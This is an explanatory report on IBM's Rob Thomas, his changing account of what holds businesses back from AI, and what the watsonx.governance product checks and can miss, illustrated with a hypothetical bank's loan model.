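# Rob Thomas on trust, AI governance and IBM's watsonx platform

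## Who is Rob Thomas, and what is watsonx?

Rob Thomas runs IBM's software business and is the company's chief commercial officer. Watsonx is IBM's platform for offering AI to other businesses, and is made up of connected software products. IBM announced it in May 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or other content) to the attention of company boards. Thomas has promoted watsonx ever since, largely by arguing that companies hold back from AI partly because they do not trust it, and that IBM can give them reason to.

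### Thomas's career

Thomas has spent more than 20 years at IBM, in consulting, microelectronics and software, including several years in Tokyo, according to Fortune's *Rob Thomas*. In 2019 he was general manager of IBM Data and Watson AI, and was already listing the obstacles that keep companies from adopting AI. Potomac Officers Club's *Rob Thomas, SVP of Software, Cloud and Data Platforms at IBM* describes the unit as a multi-billion-dollar business with over 7,000 employees. He became a senior vice president in April 2020, at first for cloud and data. He then led IBM Global Markets, where he was responsible for worldwide revenue and profit, according to Eventible's *Rob Thomas*.

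Arvind Krishna, IBM's chairman and chief executive, promoted Thomas to chief commercial officer in January 2023. Tom Rosamilia, who had led IBM Software, was preparing to retire, according to Channel Futures' *IBM Makes Key Executive Changes, Taps Rob Thomas as Chief Commercial Officer* (2023). Thomas was still senior vice president of software and chief commercial officer at IBM's Think conference in May 2026, which TechChannel's *Scaling AI Beyond the 'Lightbulb' Stage* (2026) covered.

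Thomas has also written four books on technology and business, including *The AI Ladder* and, in 2025, *AI Value Creators*. According to *Rob Thomas*, a profile by Vanderbilt University, where he studied, his duties range from the design of IBM's software to the company's worldwide sales. He is therefore responsible for selling the products he recommends, so his account of what businesses need is also part of a sales pitch.

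### Why IBM had something to prove

The name watsonx recalls Watson, an earlier IBM system that IBM scientist David Ferrucci proposed in 2006. He wanted to advance natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, by building a computer that could win question-and-answer games, according to Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* (2021). In 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings, the best-known champion of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM promised that a technological revolution would follow. Ten years later, Lohr (2021) reported in the New York Times article *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* that Watson had neither transformed industries nor made IBM rich.

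Watson's most public setbacks came in health care, where hopes for it had been highest. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began a Watson pilot in 2013, spent $62 million on it, and stopped without reaching its goals. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell a large part of its Watson Health division to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, for a reported $1 billion. The sale closed that June, and the business became a separate company, Merative.

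Watson did find customers for simpler work, mainly automating replies to customer enquiries. IBM counted 40,000 Watson customers in 2021, more than double the number four years earlier, according to the excerpt from Lohr's article in Slashdot's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021). The count doesn't show how much they paid or how much use they got from it. When IBM returned with watsonx, Axios' *IBM's generative AI strike force* recalled the quiz victory, counted ten consecutive years of falling revenue after it, and concluded that IBM had "a lot to prove". That revenue came from all of IBM's businesses, so its fall is a poor measure of Watson alone, but it helps explain why buyers might be somewhat cautious about a second round of promises.

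Thomas gave his own, technical explanation of the Watson years in a joint interview with Dario Gil, then IBM's director of research, on *The Six Five Insider at IBM Think* (2023), a webcast by the technology analysts Futurum Group. He recalled that machine learning in that era was "really hard" because "you spend a lot of time annotating data", and that some projects worked while others did not. For example, a bank that wanted AI to help with loan decisions might have had to collect thousands of past applications and have staff label each one, and the finished model would have been of little use for anything else.

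A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The same bank can start with a model that already handles ordinary language and adapt it to loan applications with much less labelling. Thomas said he and Gil began working on such models around 2020 because they could make AI more accessible. He added that IBM had already paid for the expensive initial training, and clients could concentrate on bringing their own data and running the models.

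This is a fair account of what changed in the technology, but it leaves out the gap between what IBM had promised for Watson and what Watson did. That gap was Lohr's subject, and it gave IBM a trust problem of its own.

### The vocabulary of trust

The bank will need a few more terms before it can judge what IBM is selling.

AI governance is the set of rules, records, checks and named responsibilities an organisation uses to control its AI systems. At the bank, it would determine who may approve a new loan model and who is responsible for its mistakes. Data provenance is the record of where a model's training data came from and how the model's developers filtered and processed that data. The bank would want to see this record before using the model on customers' applications. Explainability is how well people can find out why a model gave a particular output, such as a recommendation to reject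 an applicant. Bias monitoring means repeatedly measuring whether a deployed model treats groups of people differently, for instance by comparing each month how often it recommends loans for men and for women with similar finances. IP indemnity is a supplier's contractual promise to defend a customer against intellectual property claims and cover the cost, within stated limits. It would matter if a publisher sued the bank over text the model had produced.

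Speaking to Axios at the time of the launch, Krishna distinguished explainability from bias monitoring. He said that anyone who claims a large AI model is explainable "is not being completely truthful", since such models cannot be explained in terms of reasoning and logic. He thought that a supplier could still show a model's source data, and that outsiders could measure whether its answers were biased by gender, age or postcode. The bank could therefore discover that the model recommends fewer loans in one district and still be unable to tell a particular applicant there why it recommended against lending to him.

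### The launch and the three products

IBM announced watsonx on 9 May 2023 at the Think conference in Orlando, Florida. In the launch release, IBM (2023) divided the platform into three products. Krishna focused on cost, scale and control in the release, saying that clients could build AI across their whole business "while retaining full control of their data".

Watsonx.ai is what IBM called a studio, a workspace where developers train, test, tune and deploy AI, including both older kinds of machine learning and generative AI. It came with a library of foundation models, some IBM's own (the family it now calls Granite) and thousands more from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. IBM described early models for code, for language, and for climate and satellite data. The bank's developers would pick a language model here, adapt it to loan applications, and deploy it.

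Watsonx.data stores data and prepares it for use. It is a "lakehouse", which combines the cheap bulk storage of a data lake with the orderly searching of a data warehouse. A bank that keeps some records on its own machines and others with two or three cloud companies could search them all from one place and collect the examples it needs to tune its loan model. IBM advertised savings of up to 50 percent on data warehouse costs, but according to a footnote, that figure comes from comparing published list prices, not from what customers saved.

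Watsonx.governance records, assesses and monitors AI models and applications. IBM promised in May that it would replace slow manual paperwork, produce documentation, and detect bias and drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as new cases come to differ from those a model learned from. Gil told the Futurum Group's interviewers that this work never ends because a company may get new data it wants to add, decide to remove old data from the training set, or face a new regulation. The bank could face all three in a single year with one loan model. IBM also wrote in the release that the documentation would help "drive transparent and explainable outcomes", a looser use of the word than Krishna's with Axios the same week.

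On 11 July 2023, Kareem Yusuf, then senior vice president for product management in IBM's software business, announced in *IBM watsonx is now available to help meet enterprises' AI for business* (2023) that watsonx.ai and watsonx.data were on sale, after trials with more than 150 users. In *Exploring the AI and data capabilities of watsonx*, IBM said it expected to release watsonx.governance in November. On 14 November, IBM (2023) announced general availability for early December, and ITPro's *IBM's watsonx.governance promises to build trust in generative AI* (2023) gave the date as 5 December.

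For almost five months, customers could build and run generative AI on watsonx without its governance component, though they had some help from IBM's older tools for managing conventional machine-learning models. This release order fits poorly with Yusuf's advice in July that governance "should never be an afterthought" and that customers should address it from the start.

### What Thomas said at the launch

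Thomas credited OpenAI with stirring up interest in AI. He told the Futurum Group's interviewers that every chief executive he had spoken to since then had said much the same thing: "we're unsure of what to do". They were convinced the technology had something to offer, but wanted to know how their businesses could benefit from it and how to avoid the pitfalls they kept reading about. Only the second concern is strictly about trust, since a bank may fully trust a model and still not know whether it will make lending cheaper.

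Thomas said IBM's answer would be something "that's trusted, that's scalable, that's adaptable". He explained only "adaptable", by which he meant that clients could use IBM's models, build their own, or take open-source ones. At a preview of watsonx, Gil said that rival systems like ChatGPT were "not ready for primetime" because they made up facts. Axios, which reported the remark, also observed that IBM was not the only company claiming to be responsible, since OpenAI was publicising the risk analysis it carried out before releasing its models.

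Thomas talked mainly about productivity when he described what companies would do with AI. The first uses would be "about doing more with less", he said, and the search for new revenue could come later. He said the British bank NatWest now handled 80 percent of its customer service with software and had moved its staff to harder problems, and its customer satisfaction score had risen by 20 points. IBM had automated 94 percent of what people used to do in some of its own human resources work. At Novaland, a property company, manual interventions in cybersecurity had fallen from a thousand a day to fewer than a hundred. Thomas gave these figures in conversation and said little about how anyone measured them. All the examples are about saving labour. He did not describe a company that had avoided AI out of distrust and changed its mind once it had better controls.

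Yusuf made the stronger claim about trust that year. In the November release, he said boards and chief executives wanted the rewards of powerful models, but that a lack of transparency and an inability to govern those models "have been holding them back".

At a virtual press conference, a reporter asked Thomas what watsonx would mean for IBM's partners, the consultancies and service firms that resell and install its products. CRN's *IBM Think 2023* (2023) quotes his reply. Thomas said that AI adoption had doubled since 2017, even before the move to generative AI, and he thought it would be "pushing 100 percent", or somewhere from 80 to 100 percent, in another four or five years. "All of that is opportunity for partners," he added.

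He gave the estimate off the cuff, saying "I don't know" partway through, and did not define adoption. If he meant the share of companies that use AI at all, a bank with one chatbot on its website counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its lending around AI. The forecast period ends between May 2027 and May 2028.

Near-universal adoption within five years is also a little hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust seriously slows adoption. Either suppliers would have to remove the distrust very quickly, or companies would have to go ahead in spite of it. In the same press conference, Thomas said that once clients' interest was settled, they asked for practical help with building a model, cleaning up their data, turning the result into a business outcome, and changing the way people worked.

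### Watsonx in 2026

IBM has since extended the platform to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over several steps. Watsonx Orchestrate is its product for building, deploying and managing them, and in February 2026 IBM arranged to add voice capabilities from the company Deepgram, according to *IBM's enterprise AI operating model takes shape* (Gayton, 2026). By October 2026 Krishna was presenting watsonx to financial analysts as one of four IBM platforms, alongside the newly acquired Confluent, which supplies real-time company data. Kovar (2026) reports in *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* that Krishna told them building more agents "will not be enough" and that the advantage would go to companies able to run AI securely and efficiently.

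Thomas had made a similar point in May, comparing AI to electricity in its early days, when people used it mostly for lightbulbs. According to TechChannel's account of the event, IBM said AI companies were competing more over deployment in large organisations than over who builds the best model.

IBM's total sales of AI-related software and consulting had reached more than $12.5 billion by the fourth quarter of 2025, Gayton reported, up from $9.5 billion a quarter earlier. That total combines consulting contracts with software, so it does not show how much customers spend on watsonx itself, or how many of them bought it for governance.

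## What does Thomas say holds businesses back, and is he right?

Thomas has been answering this question in public since 2019, and his answer has changed. He cites data, skills and company culture nearly every time. He listed trust among his top three obstacles in 2019, left it out of several of his main answers in 2025, and named it again in 2026, along with fear.

### Data, skills and trust in 2019

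At an IBM conference on data and AI in Miami in October 2019, Thomas named data, skills and lack of trust in AI models as the three biggest inhibitors of adoption, according to *IBM Confronts AI Resistance* (Vizard, 2019). Business leaders often didn't know what data a model needed, and when they did, the data was often in a silo, a system other departments couldn't get into. On skills, Thomas cited a McKinsey estimate that the United States could soon be short of some 250,000 data scientists, according to TechTarget's *IBM AI executive talks AI adoption in the enterprise*. TechTarget attributed the lack of trust to the widespread problems biased algorithms had caused and to business users' inability to get an explanation of what many models did. A buyer can check for both faults. For example, a bank that suspects a loan model of bias can test it on past applications, and may find that the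 bias is real.

Thomas gave other reasons that same week. RTInsights' *Rob Thomas of IBM Talks AI Anywhere* (2019) drew a similar list of skills, tools and confidence from his keynote, but put culture above all of them. He wanted companies to run 100 AI experiments a year, knowing that more than half would fail, but thought many company cultures were unsuited to this. When companies said they lacked the budget, he took it to mean they had chosen to spend the money on something else.

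Vizard also described many business leaders as "downright fearful" that a model might treat customers badly on a large scale, or make staff redundant and cause conflict inside the company. This fear was already present in 2019 and was separate from distrust of the models.

Six months later, Thomas and his IBM colleague Paul Zikopoulos published *The AI Ladder* (2020), which describes a method with four rungs: collect, organize, analyze and infuse. A bank following it would first make its loan records accessible, wherever they are stored. It would then organize them well enough for staff to rely on, build and check its model, and finally make the model part of its loan officers' daily work. Webb (2019), in *AI is computer science disguised as hard work*, quotes Thomas's slogan for the early rungs, "there is no AI without IA", where IA stands for information architecture, the way a company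 arranges its data. Trust belongs to the third rung, so the bank has two large jobs to finish before it has a model to trust or distrust. The book's chapter on getting started opens with managing change across the whole organisation.

### Uses that pay

By late 2022, Thomas thought "a fundamental misunderstanding" might be holding businesses back. In Futurum Group's *The Six Five with IBM's Rob Thomas on Accelerating AI Adoption*, he suggested that companies saw AI as something separate to buy, when it was really an ingredient in the security, automation and data work they already did. He described the useful applications as "kind of boring", such as matching records, which is tedious to do by hand. He did mention trusted AI, but as one of three things he said set IBM's Watson apart.

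IBM promoted trusted AI when it launched watsonx in 2023, but in his 2025 interviews Thomas mostly talked about culture, data and skills. At Davos that January, in Futurum Group's *IBM's Rob Thomas on Generative AI*, he said AI would disrupt how a company works and some of its jobs, and that companies "scared of that" would quickly fall behind. He did treat companies' worry about getting locked in to a single language model as reasonable, and he recommended open source as the solution.

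In May 2025 Daniel Newman, Futurum Group's chief executive, asked Thomas what was stopping clients from turning their trials into full-scale systems. Thomas replied that it "always comes down to either data or skills" and didn't mention trust (Futurum Group, *Delivering on the AI Promise*, 2025). A company has to prepare its data before a model can work accurately with it, and it needs people who know how to do that. He added that IBM's consultants could provide the skills.

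*AI Value Creators* (Thomas, Zikopoulos and Soule, 2025) had just come out, and Thomas described it to Newman as a handbook for anyone who wants to get value out of AI. It begins with the Statue of Liberty, whose sculptor took great care over hair that nobody in the 1870s expected to see from above. Thomas's moral was that companies should choose their uses of AI precisely instead of trying a thousand things and hoping. This was quite a change from his earlier call for 100 experiments a year. The book has a chapter on governance, so he hadn't lost interest in the subject, but it wasn't the first thing he mentioned when people asked him what the obstacle was.

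### The light bulb

In an October essay for Fortune, *The AI bubble debate misses the point*, Thomas (2025) compares chatbots to the first light bulbs in factories. When electricity reached factories in the late 1800s, owners replaced gas lamps with light bulbs, which made the workplaces brighter and safer. The large gains came later, when owners rearranged production around electric motors. Thomas argues that chatbots likewise save minutes on routine tasks but leave the business as it was.

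In the essay, Thomas sorts companies into three stages. In the first, they panic and want some AI so as not to be left out. In the second, where he placed the industry in 2025, they ask for a chatbot. In the third, which few had reached, they want AI that does complex work inside their own systems. He cites a 95 percent failure rate for AI spending, without a source, and a June McKinsey survey in which 80 percent of companies reported no meaningful effect on profit.

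The essay doesn't mention trust, and it answers a slightly different question from the one Thomas took up in 2019. A company that bought a chatbot and got little from it has already adopted AI, and its problem is a poor return. Distrust might explain why one company never started or why another stopped at the chatbot, but Thomas blames a lack of ambition and of well-chosen uses.

He came closer to the subject of trust in a Fortune interview later that month, *IBM's Rob Thomas on why companies fail at innovation* (2025). He described what he calls the "100% fallacy", in which people refuse to use AI until it is perfectly accurate, although the humans now doing the work are not. He was blunter at Davos in January 2026, saying in *The View From Davos with IBM's Rob Thomas* (2026) that an AI mistake is "not a valid excuse" for holding back, because people get plenty wrong too.

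For much office work this is sensible. Suppose a bank's clerks misfile five forms in a hundred and software misfiles two. Insisting on zero errors would cost the bank money and leave its customers worse off. The argument is weaker for loan decisions. Different loan officers tend to make different mistakes, whereas one model can repeat the same mistake on every application of a certain type. The bank can also ask an officer for the reasons behind a decision, but Krishna said in 2023 that nobody can honestly promise those reasons from a large AI model.

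Asked at Davos why AI spending so often fails to produce value, Thomas put culture first. He said managers need the courage to change or abolish existing processes, and he thought the push had to come from the top, at least at first. He guessed that 95 percent of companies had so far made only token use of AI, such as having it write emails that other AI summarises. He also said that the operating margins of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had risen from 13 percent in 2019 to 19 percent in late 2025, but that he wasn't sure AI had anything to do with it.

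### The operating model, and what Thomas tells companies to do

At IBM's Think conference in May 2026, Thomas and Krishna wanted companies to go beyond individual AI tools and adopt an "AI operating model". An operating model is the way a company divides its work among people, software and data. TechChannel listed four pillars for IBM's version: agents, data, automation and hybrid infrastructure (a mix of a company's own computers and rented ones). The consultancy Bain, which has a partnership with IBM, gave a different four in *IBM Think 2026* (2026), reporting that Thomas organised the argument around intelligence, action, operations and trust.

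So trust was a concern again, at least in Bain's account, and agents are a good reason for that. IBM expected companies to soon have 120 non-human identities, such as agents with their own log-ins, for every human one. A bank can't supervise those the way it supervises staff. At Think, Thomas described an "AI divide" between companies that want to lead and those content to follow fast, and he advised against following.

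Thomas's practical advice over 2025 and 2026 is fairly consistent. Before deployment, the bank's executives should ask themselves whether they truly believe technology decides how well the bank competes. They should then pick a dull, repetitive back-office task, perhaps checking the paperwork for loan applications, drop any unnecessary steps, and prepare the data for the rest. They also need a measure of success, but Thomas has wavered on what it should be. In the light-bulb essay he urged companies to look beyond cost savings, because AI changes how they create value. At Davos three months later, he said that cutting the cost of an existing process was "pretty much all that matters", with speed almost as important.

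During deployment, Thomas's advice is that the bank should put an early version to work and improve it as it is used. Senior managers should use AI themselves, because he doubts they can persuade others to use it if they don't. Staff will need retraining, and people should stay involved when agents do the work. In May 2025 Thomas was "very skeptical" that a company could soon give an agent a goal and leave it to choose and perform all fifty tasks needed to reach it.

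IBM is his main example. He put its gains from automating work like employment verification and procurement at $4.5 billion by the end of 2025 and more than $5 billion by May 2026. These are IBM's own totals, and they don't show how much came from AI and how much from simpler automation or a smaller back office. His advice also mostly lacks a rule for when to stop. In these interviews, Thomas says much more about getting a hesitant company to start than about how it would discover that a system wasn't good enough to use.

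### Does "fear" mean "lack of trust"?

On 15 October 2026 Thomas spoke at a summit held by Sierra Ventures, a venture capital firm. He reportedly said that the main obstacle to AI in business is fear, not the technology, both inside companies and in the way the industry talks about its products. This is a summary from *Robert Thomas*, a profile that CEOInterviews.AI produced with AI assistance. The profile quotes him directly on suppliers: "I think scaring the customers is a bad idea." He added that "obviously we should have the right safeguards". He also said IBM had become too averse to risk and had spent six years trying to correct that.

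Distrust and fear call for different remedies. A bank that distrusts a loan model has made a judgement about it, and may be right. The supplier has to answer with test results, records and controls, and if the results are bad, the bank should not buy the model. Calling the bank afraid suggests that it is mistaken and that encouragement would fix the problem. Thomas seems to mean it that way at least some of the time. According to the same profile, earlier in 2026 he called fear "the most incorrect thing" about AI and followed this with an argument about economic growth, which doesn't address whether a particular model is biased.

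However, some of the fear he describes has nothing to do with distrust. A loan officer who expects to lose her job to a model may think it works very well. Better monitoring would not reassure her, and proof that the model is accurate could make her more worried. Vizard had reported this fear in 2019 and Thomas discussed it at Davos in 2025, so he has reason to treat it as a separate obstacle. But it is not the same as lack of trust, because a company may have either problem without the other. Thomas also asks for safeguards, which concedes that some of the worry is justified.

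IBM's own publicity makes Thomas's advice about scaring customers a little awkward. The day before he gave it, IBM announced in a press release headline that eight in ten companies had seen an AI incident reach their board or top executives. In June, it had published *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026), in which 91 percent of respondents did not fully understand what their AI systems depended on.

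### What IBM's surveys found

The oldest relevant figure supports the 2019 diagnosis. *A differentiated approach to AI foundation models*, an IBM white paper from May 2024, reported that 61 percent of chief executives saw concerns about data lineage (the path data takes through a company's systems) and provenance as a barrier to adopting generative AI. IBM credited the figure to its own guide for chief executives, published that January, but gave neither the sample size nor the wording of the question. The paper also cited the guide's finding that 50 percent were already building generative AI into their products and services. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11 percent saw the barrier and were already building with generative AI.

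In 2026, Bain reported that 83 percent of chief executives in an IBM survey thought success with AI depended more on adoption than on the technology itself, again without giving the sample or the question. This suggests that culture is an obstacle, which fits what Thomas has said about getting people to change how they work. Distrust may also play a part, since it is one of the reasons employees don't use a new tool.

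In June IBM (2026) published a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries and territories, which it had conducted with Oxford Economics between January and April. Of these executives, 77 percent said AI adoption was already outpacing their ability to govern it, and 59 percent named security and compliance concerns as top barriers to using more agents. Their organisations had an average of 54 incidents in the past year in which an agent did something unintended or harmful and a person had to correct it. About nine of those 54 took more than four hours to contain. Given these figures, executives who are cautious about AI aren't obviously acting out of fear.

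IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), the October study, reports a survey by the research firm Censuswide of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. Censuswide asked what their organisations do when they want to deploy AI faster than their governance is ready for. A third delay until it is ready, while 56 percent carry on within agreed risk limits. If executives describe their own habits accurately, governance holds back a large minority of companies, but most go ahead before it is ready. Only 40 percent of those whose boards or top executives had dealt with an incident reported changing their AI governance policies or frameworks in response.

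The figure most favourable to Thomas's older view came in November. IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) reports that 75 percent of 1,667 executives in charge of AI, surveyed from April to June, said that governance, risk or compliance delays "AI-driven action". That could mean a six-month wait for permission to launch a loan model, or an hour's wait while someone reviews a decision the model has already made. Some of those delays are an intended part of governance. Some of these executives may also be complaining of too much governance, whereas Yusuf argued in 2023 that too little was holding companies back.

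### Why a ticked box doesn't explain a delay

If the bank's loan project is a year late because nobody has cleaned up the records, the head of technology might still tick data, skills and security on a survey of barriers, since all three worry her. Her answer would be honest, but the published results would count security as a barrier even though fixing it would not have brought the launch forward. She may also prefer to blame compliance when the project never had a clear purpose. To find out what caused the delay, a researcher would have to follow projects over time, or compare similar companies before and after one of them improved its controls.

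In IBM's June study, organisations that build control into their AI systems run 16 times as many agents as those that govern by hand. They also have 25 percent fewer incidents. Thomas could fairly cite this as a sign that control gives companies the confidence to do more. But a company with excellent engineers and plenty of money would probably have both better controls and more agents, even if neither caused the other.

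A survey of chief AI officers also probably misses companies that looked at AI and decided they had no use for it, since they have little reason to employ one. A better survey would ask companies that don't use AI why they don't, and offer "we have no use for it" as an answer alongside cost, skills, data and trust. None of the outside figures in Thomas's essay and interviews come from a survey like that. He cites the McKinsey survey for its results on profit. In January 2025 Newman told him about a study of 213 chief executives by Futurum Group and the consultancy Kearney, in which almost 80 percent of the companies failing at AI blamed a chief executive and board who had controlled it too tightly. That suggests another obstacle, and makes Thomas's later advice to drive AI from the top look risky. This evidence doesn't show how trust ranks among companies that have stayed away from AI altogether.

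### Where distrust could matter most

The best case for Thomas starts from the fact that companies trust AI with some tasks and not others. A bank may let a model summarise its meetings but refuse to let the same model reject a mortgage application. In a survey, the bank counts as an AI user and its distrust doesn't show up in the average, even though the mortgage decision is worth far more to it than the meeting notes.

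This would also connect the two halves of his diagnosis. The light-bulb uses he complains about, email summaries and meeting preparation, are mostly ones where a mistake does little harm. Redesigning how a bank lends or a hospital treats patients should produce larger gains, but a mistake there can harm someone and bring in a regulator. Companies may be stuck with the light-bulb uses because they don't trust AI with anything else. Thomas doesn't make this argument in the essay, though it would serve him better than telling customers that mistakes are no excuse.

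IBM's October survey lends this idea some support. In the European Union, 41 percent of executives were speeding up their spending on governance ahead of December 2027, when the AI Act's obligations for high-risk uses, such as judging creditworthiness, are due to apply. In Britain, executives cited their industry regulator's expectations more often than any other reason for such spending. Companies like the bank are clearly thinking about rules, but it is harder to tell whether rules delay its loan model. The barrier figures IBM has publicised combine as many as 20 industries and don't separate uses such as mortgage decisions from uses such as meeting summaries.

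## What does watsonx.governance check, and what can it miss?

Watsonx.governance gives a company a process for approving AI systems and automatic measurements for monitoring them afterwards. The process depends on the quality of the answers people enter, and the measurements need data that the company may not have. The bank's loan model illustrates both problems. Suppose it begins as a conventional machine-learning model that approves or refuses applications using figures such as income and debt. The bank later adds a language model to answer customers' questions and an agent to handle the paperwork.

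### Registering and approving the loan model

An employee of the bank starts in the Governance console, the part of the product that handles risk and compliance. Following IBM's *Creating use cases with Governance console* (2025), she enters the model's purpose, names an owner, lists the departments that must review it, and records whether it uses a foundation model. Linking the entry to the laws and business processes it affects is optional. She then completes a risk questionnaire and an assessment of which regulations apply.

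IBM says the software uses the questionnaire answers to identify potential risks. The person responsible for each risk then judges how serious and how likely it is, and proposes a way to reduce it. The product's documentation includes IBM's risk atlas, a catalogue of what can go wrong with AI. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, said in Futurum Group's *The Six Five Insider with Christina Montgomery* (2024) that IBM's AI ethics board had started the atlas.

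Every listed department has to finish its review before the bank can approve the project. Developers then build the model, other staff validate it, and an AI committee decides whether to deploy it, according to IBM's *watsonx.governance Model Risk Governance (MRG) workflows* (2025). A foundation model needs its own legal, ethics and finance approvals.

watsonx.governance can miss risks because many of the answers it relies on come from people who want the project to go ahead. If the owner writes that the model only advises loan officers, when in practice the officers accept nearly all its recommendations, the software may list milder risks than it should. IBM also lets customers change these workflows, so a bank's use of watsonx.governance is weak evidence that its approvals are strict.

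### The nutrition label

IBM described watsonx.governance as a "nutrition label" for AI when it announced the product in November 2023. The nearest thing to a label is the factsheet, which the software fills in as a model moves from development to use. For the loan model, the factsheet would include the source of the training data, the form of the inputs, details of the deployment, and the latest results for accuracy, bias and drift. For a prompt sent to a language model, IBM lists the model's name and supplier, the prompt and its settings, the latest test results, and any attached documents. These entries don't show what went into the language model, so the bank has to rely on whatever the supplier discloses.

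Each new evaluation also overwrites the previous one in the factsheet. If the bank tests the loan model before release, approves it, and tests it again once it is live, the factsheet will have only the live results. If a regulator later asks what the committee saw when it approved the model, the bank will need a report it exported at the time or a history stored elsewhere. A reviewer quoted in AWS's marketplace listing, *IBM watsonx.governance as a Service*, complained about this overwriting but added that OpenScale, IBM's monitoring service, keeps the history.

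### Checking for bias

A common test for bias is the disparate impact ratio. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* defines it as the share of favourable outcomes in the group the bank is concerned about, divided by the share in a comparison group. Suppose 400 women apply for loans and the model approves 200 of them (50 percent), while 600 men apply and it approves 420 (70 percent). The ratio is:

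0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71

IBM gives 0.80 as the usual threshold, and treats a ratio above 1.25 as bias in the other direction. If the men's approval rate stayed at 70 percent, the model would have to approve 56 percent of the women (0.80 × 0.70) to reach 0.80. That is 224 women, 24 more than before. But the bank could also pass by approving the same number of women and turning down 45 more men, which would lower the men's approval rate to 62.5 percent and raise the ratio to 0.80.

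The bank can't tell from the ratio what caused the gap, so somebody has to investigate. The women may have asked for larger loans relative to their incomes, or the model may penalise career breaks.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the model makes more mistakes about women than about men. If 200 of the women and 420 of the men would repay, and the model approved exactly those people, it would make no mistakes and still fail the test. A model that approved 60 percent of each group would score a perfect 1.0, even if it chose the men carefully and the women at random.

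IBM's *Evaluation metrics* lists the software's separate measures for this. One compares how often the model wrongly refuses people in each group. For loans this is hard to calculate, because a bank rarely learns whether someone it turned down would have repaid. According to AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics*, the guide to a similar tool from Amazon's cloud business, a model can't satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once. For example, if the two groups repay at different rates, the error-free model above has to approve them at different rates. The bank must decide which kind of fairness it wants and be ready to defend the choice.

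Once the loan model is live, IBM's fairness monitor takes the most recent applications and copies each one with only the applicant's sex changed, according to IBM's *Calculating fairness*. It runs the copies through the model, then compares the results for all the female applications, original and copied, with those for all the male ones. This is a good way to catch a model that penalizes applicants for being women.

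It could miss indirect bias, though. Suppose the model's inputs include sex but it gives sex no weight, and the whole gap comes from a penalty for career breaks. Every copy then gets the same decision as its original. Each enlarged group has the same 1,000 sets of finances and the same 620 approvals, so the comparison shows no gap. The model still approves 50 percent of the real women and 70 percent of the real men, so the bank should also calculate the plain ratio of those two rates.

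The bank also chooses how many recent applications the monitor uses. With only 50, of which 20 are from women, two extra approvals for women could raise the plain ratio from 0.71 to 0.86 and change the result from a fail to a pass. AutoAI, IBM's tool for building models automatically, can detect columns such as age, gender and religion on its own, but only when they are in English.

Given these limits, IBM promises too much when it writes in *Evaluating AI models* that its approach "ensures that models are free from bias". The software can measure some kinds of bias if the bank sets it up well, but removing the bias is a further task that may make the model less accurate.

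### Drift, and what happens after an alert

Drift can make a model worse without anyone changing it. For example, the bank may have trained its loan model on people with steady salaries, but more of its applicants now do gig work. Watsonx.governance compares recent inputs and outputs with earlier ones. By default, it does this once a day for a model that handles applications as they arrive.

Measuring accuracy directly takes longer, because it requires knowing the right answers and a borrower may take years to default. IBM says it instead estimates accuracy with a second model, which uses the inputs and the first model's confidence to predict whether the first model got each case right. This could give the bank an early warning. But if interest rates rose and people with the same incomes and debts as before began to default, the inputs would look normal and the estimate could stay high while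 real accuracy fell.

The bank sets a limit for each measure, and the software displays an alert on a dashboard when a result breaches it, as IBM's *Configuring drift v2 evaluations* explains. In IBM's standard workflow, people then decide what to do, and can change the model, restrict its use or withdraw it. Until they decide, the loan model could keep refusing applicants. An hourly bias check is of little use if the person responsible looks at the dashboard once a month. The bank needs to name someone to receive the alert, give that person authority to stop the model, and set a deadline for a decision.

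### Checking generated text

Now suppose the bank adds a language model that answers customers' questions about mortgages. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches the bank's documents for relevant passages and the model writes an answer from them. Watsonx.governance can check whether the passages are relevant to the question, whether the answer addresses the question, and whether the text contains abuse or personal information.

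It can also check what IBM calls faithfulness, the extent to which the source passages support the answer. IBM's *Faithfulness Metric* describes four ways to calculate this, with a default pass mark of 0.7. The default method measures how many of the answer's words also appear in the source. The other three compare sentences by meaning, use a second language model to assess the answer, or use Granite Guardian, an IBM model built for such checks.

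Word matching is quick, but it can miss serious errors. Suppose the bank's document reads "you may repay early without a fee after two years", and the model's answer to a customer is "you may not repay early without a fee after two years". Ten of the answer's eleven words are in the source, so by a simple count it scores about 0.91 and passes. A language model acting as judge would probably catch the error, but such judges make mistakes too.

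An answer can also be faithful to the retrieved documents and still be wrong. Red Hat's *Chapter 6. AutoRAG evaluation metrics*, from the IBM subsidiary's guide to a related tool, describes cases where the retrieved documents support an answer but don't contain the most accurate one. For example, if the bank forgot to remove last year's fee schedule, the model could accurately quote an outdated fee.

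The bias checks are less useful for generative AI, because IBM supports fairness evaluations there only when the model sorts text into categories, such as "approve" and "refuse". If the model wrote colder or less helpful replies to customers with foreign names, the disparate impact ratio wouldn't show this.

### Three things sold as explainability

Suppose an applicant asks why the bank refused her a loan. If the conventional model made the decision, the bank can find out which inputs affected it. IBM's *Explaining model transactions* (2024) describes three methods. One, LIME, looks at up to 5,000 cases similar to hers to see which inputs matter most. Another, contrastive explanation, shows how much the inputs would have to change to get a different result, so the bank might tell her that a slightly higher income would have been enough.

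SHAP divides the result among the inputs by averaging the difference each one makes. Suppose the model gives an average applicant a score of 0.60 and this applicant 0.30. With her income but an average debt, she would score 0.50. With her debt but an average income, she would score 0.45. Her income takes off 0.10 if counted first (0.60 to 0.50) and 0.15 if counted after her debt (0.45 to 0.30), an average of 0.125. The same calculation gives 0.175 for her debt, which accounts for the rest of the 0.30 drop. The bank can tell her that debt mattered more, but this doesn't show that the model was right to weigh debt so heavily.

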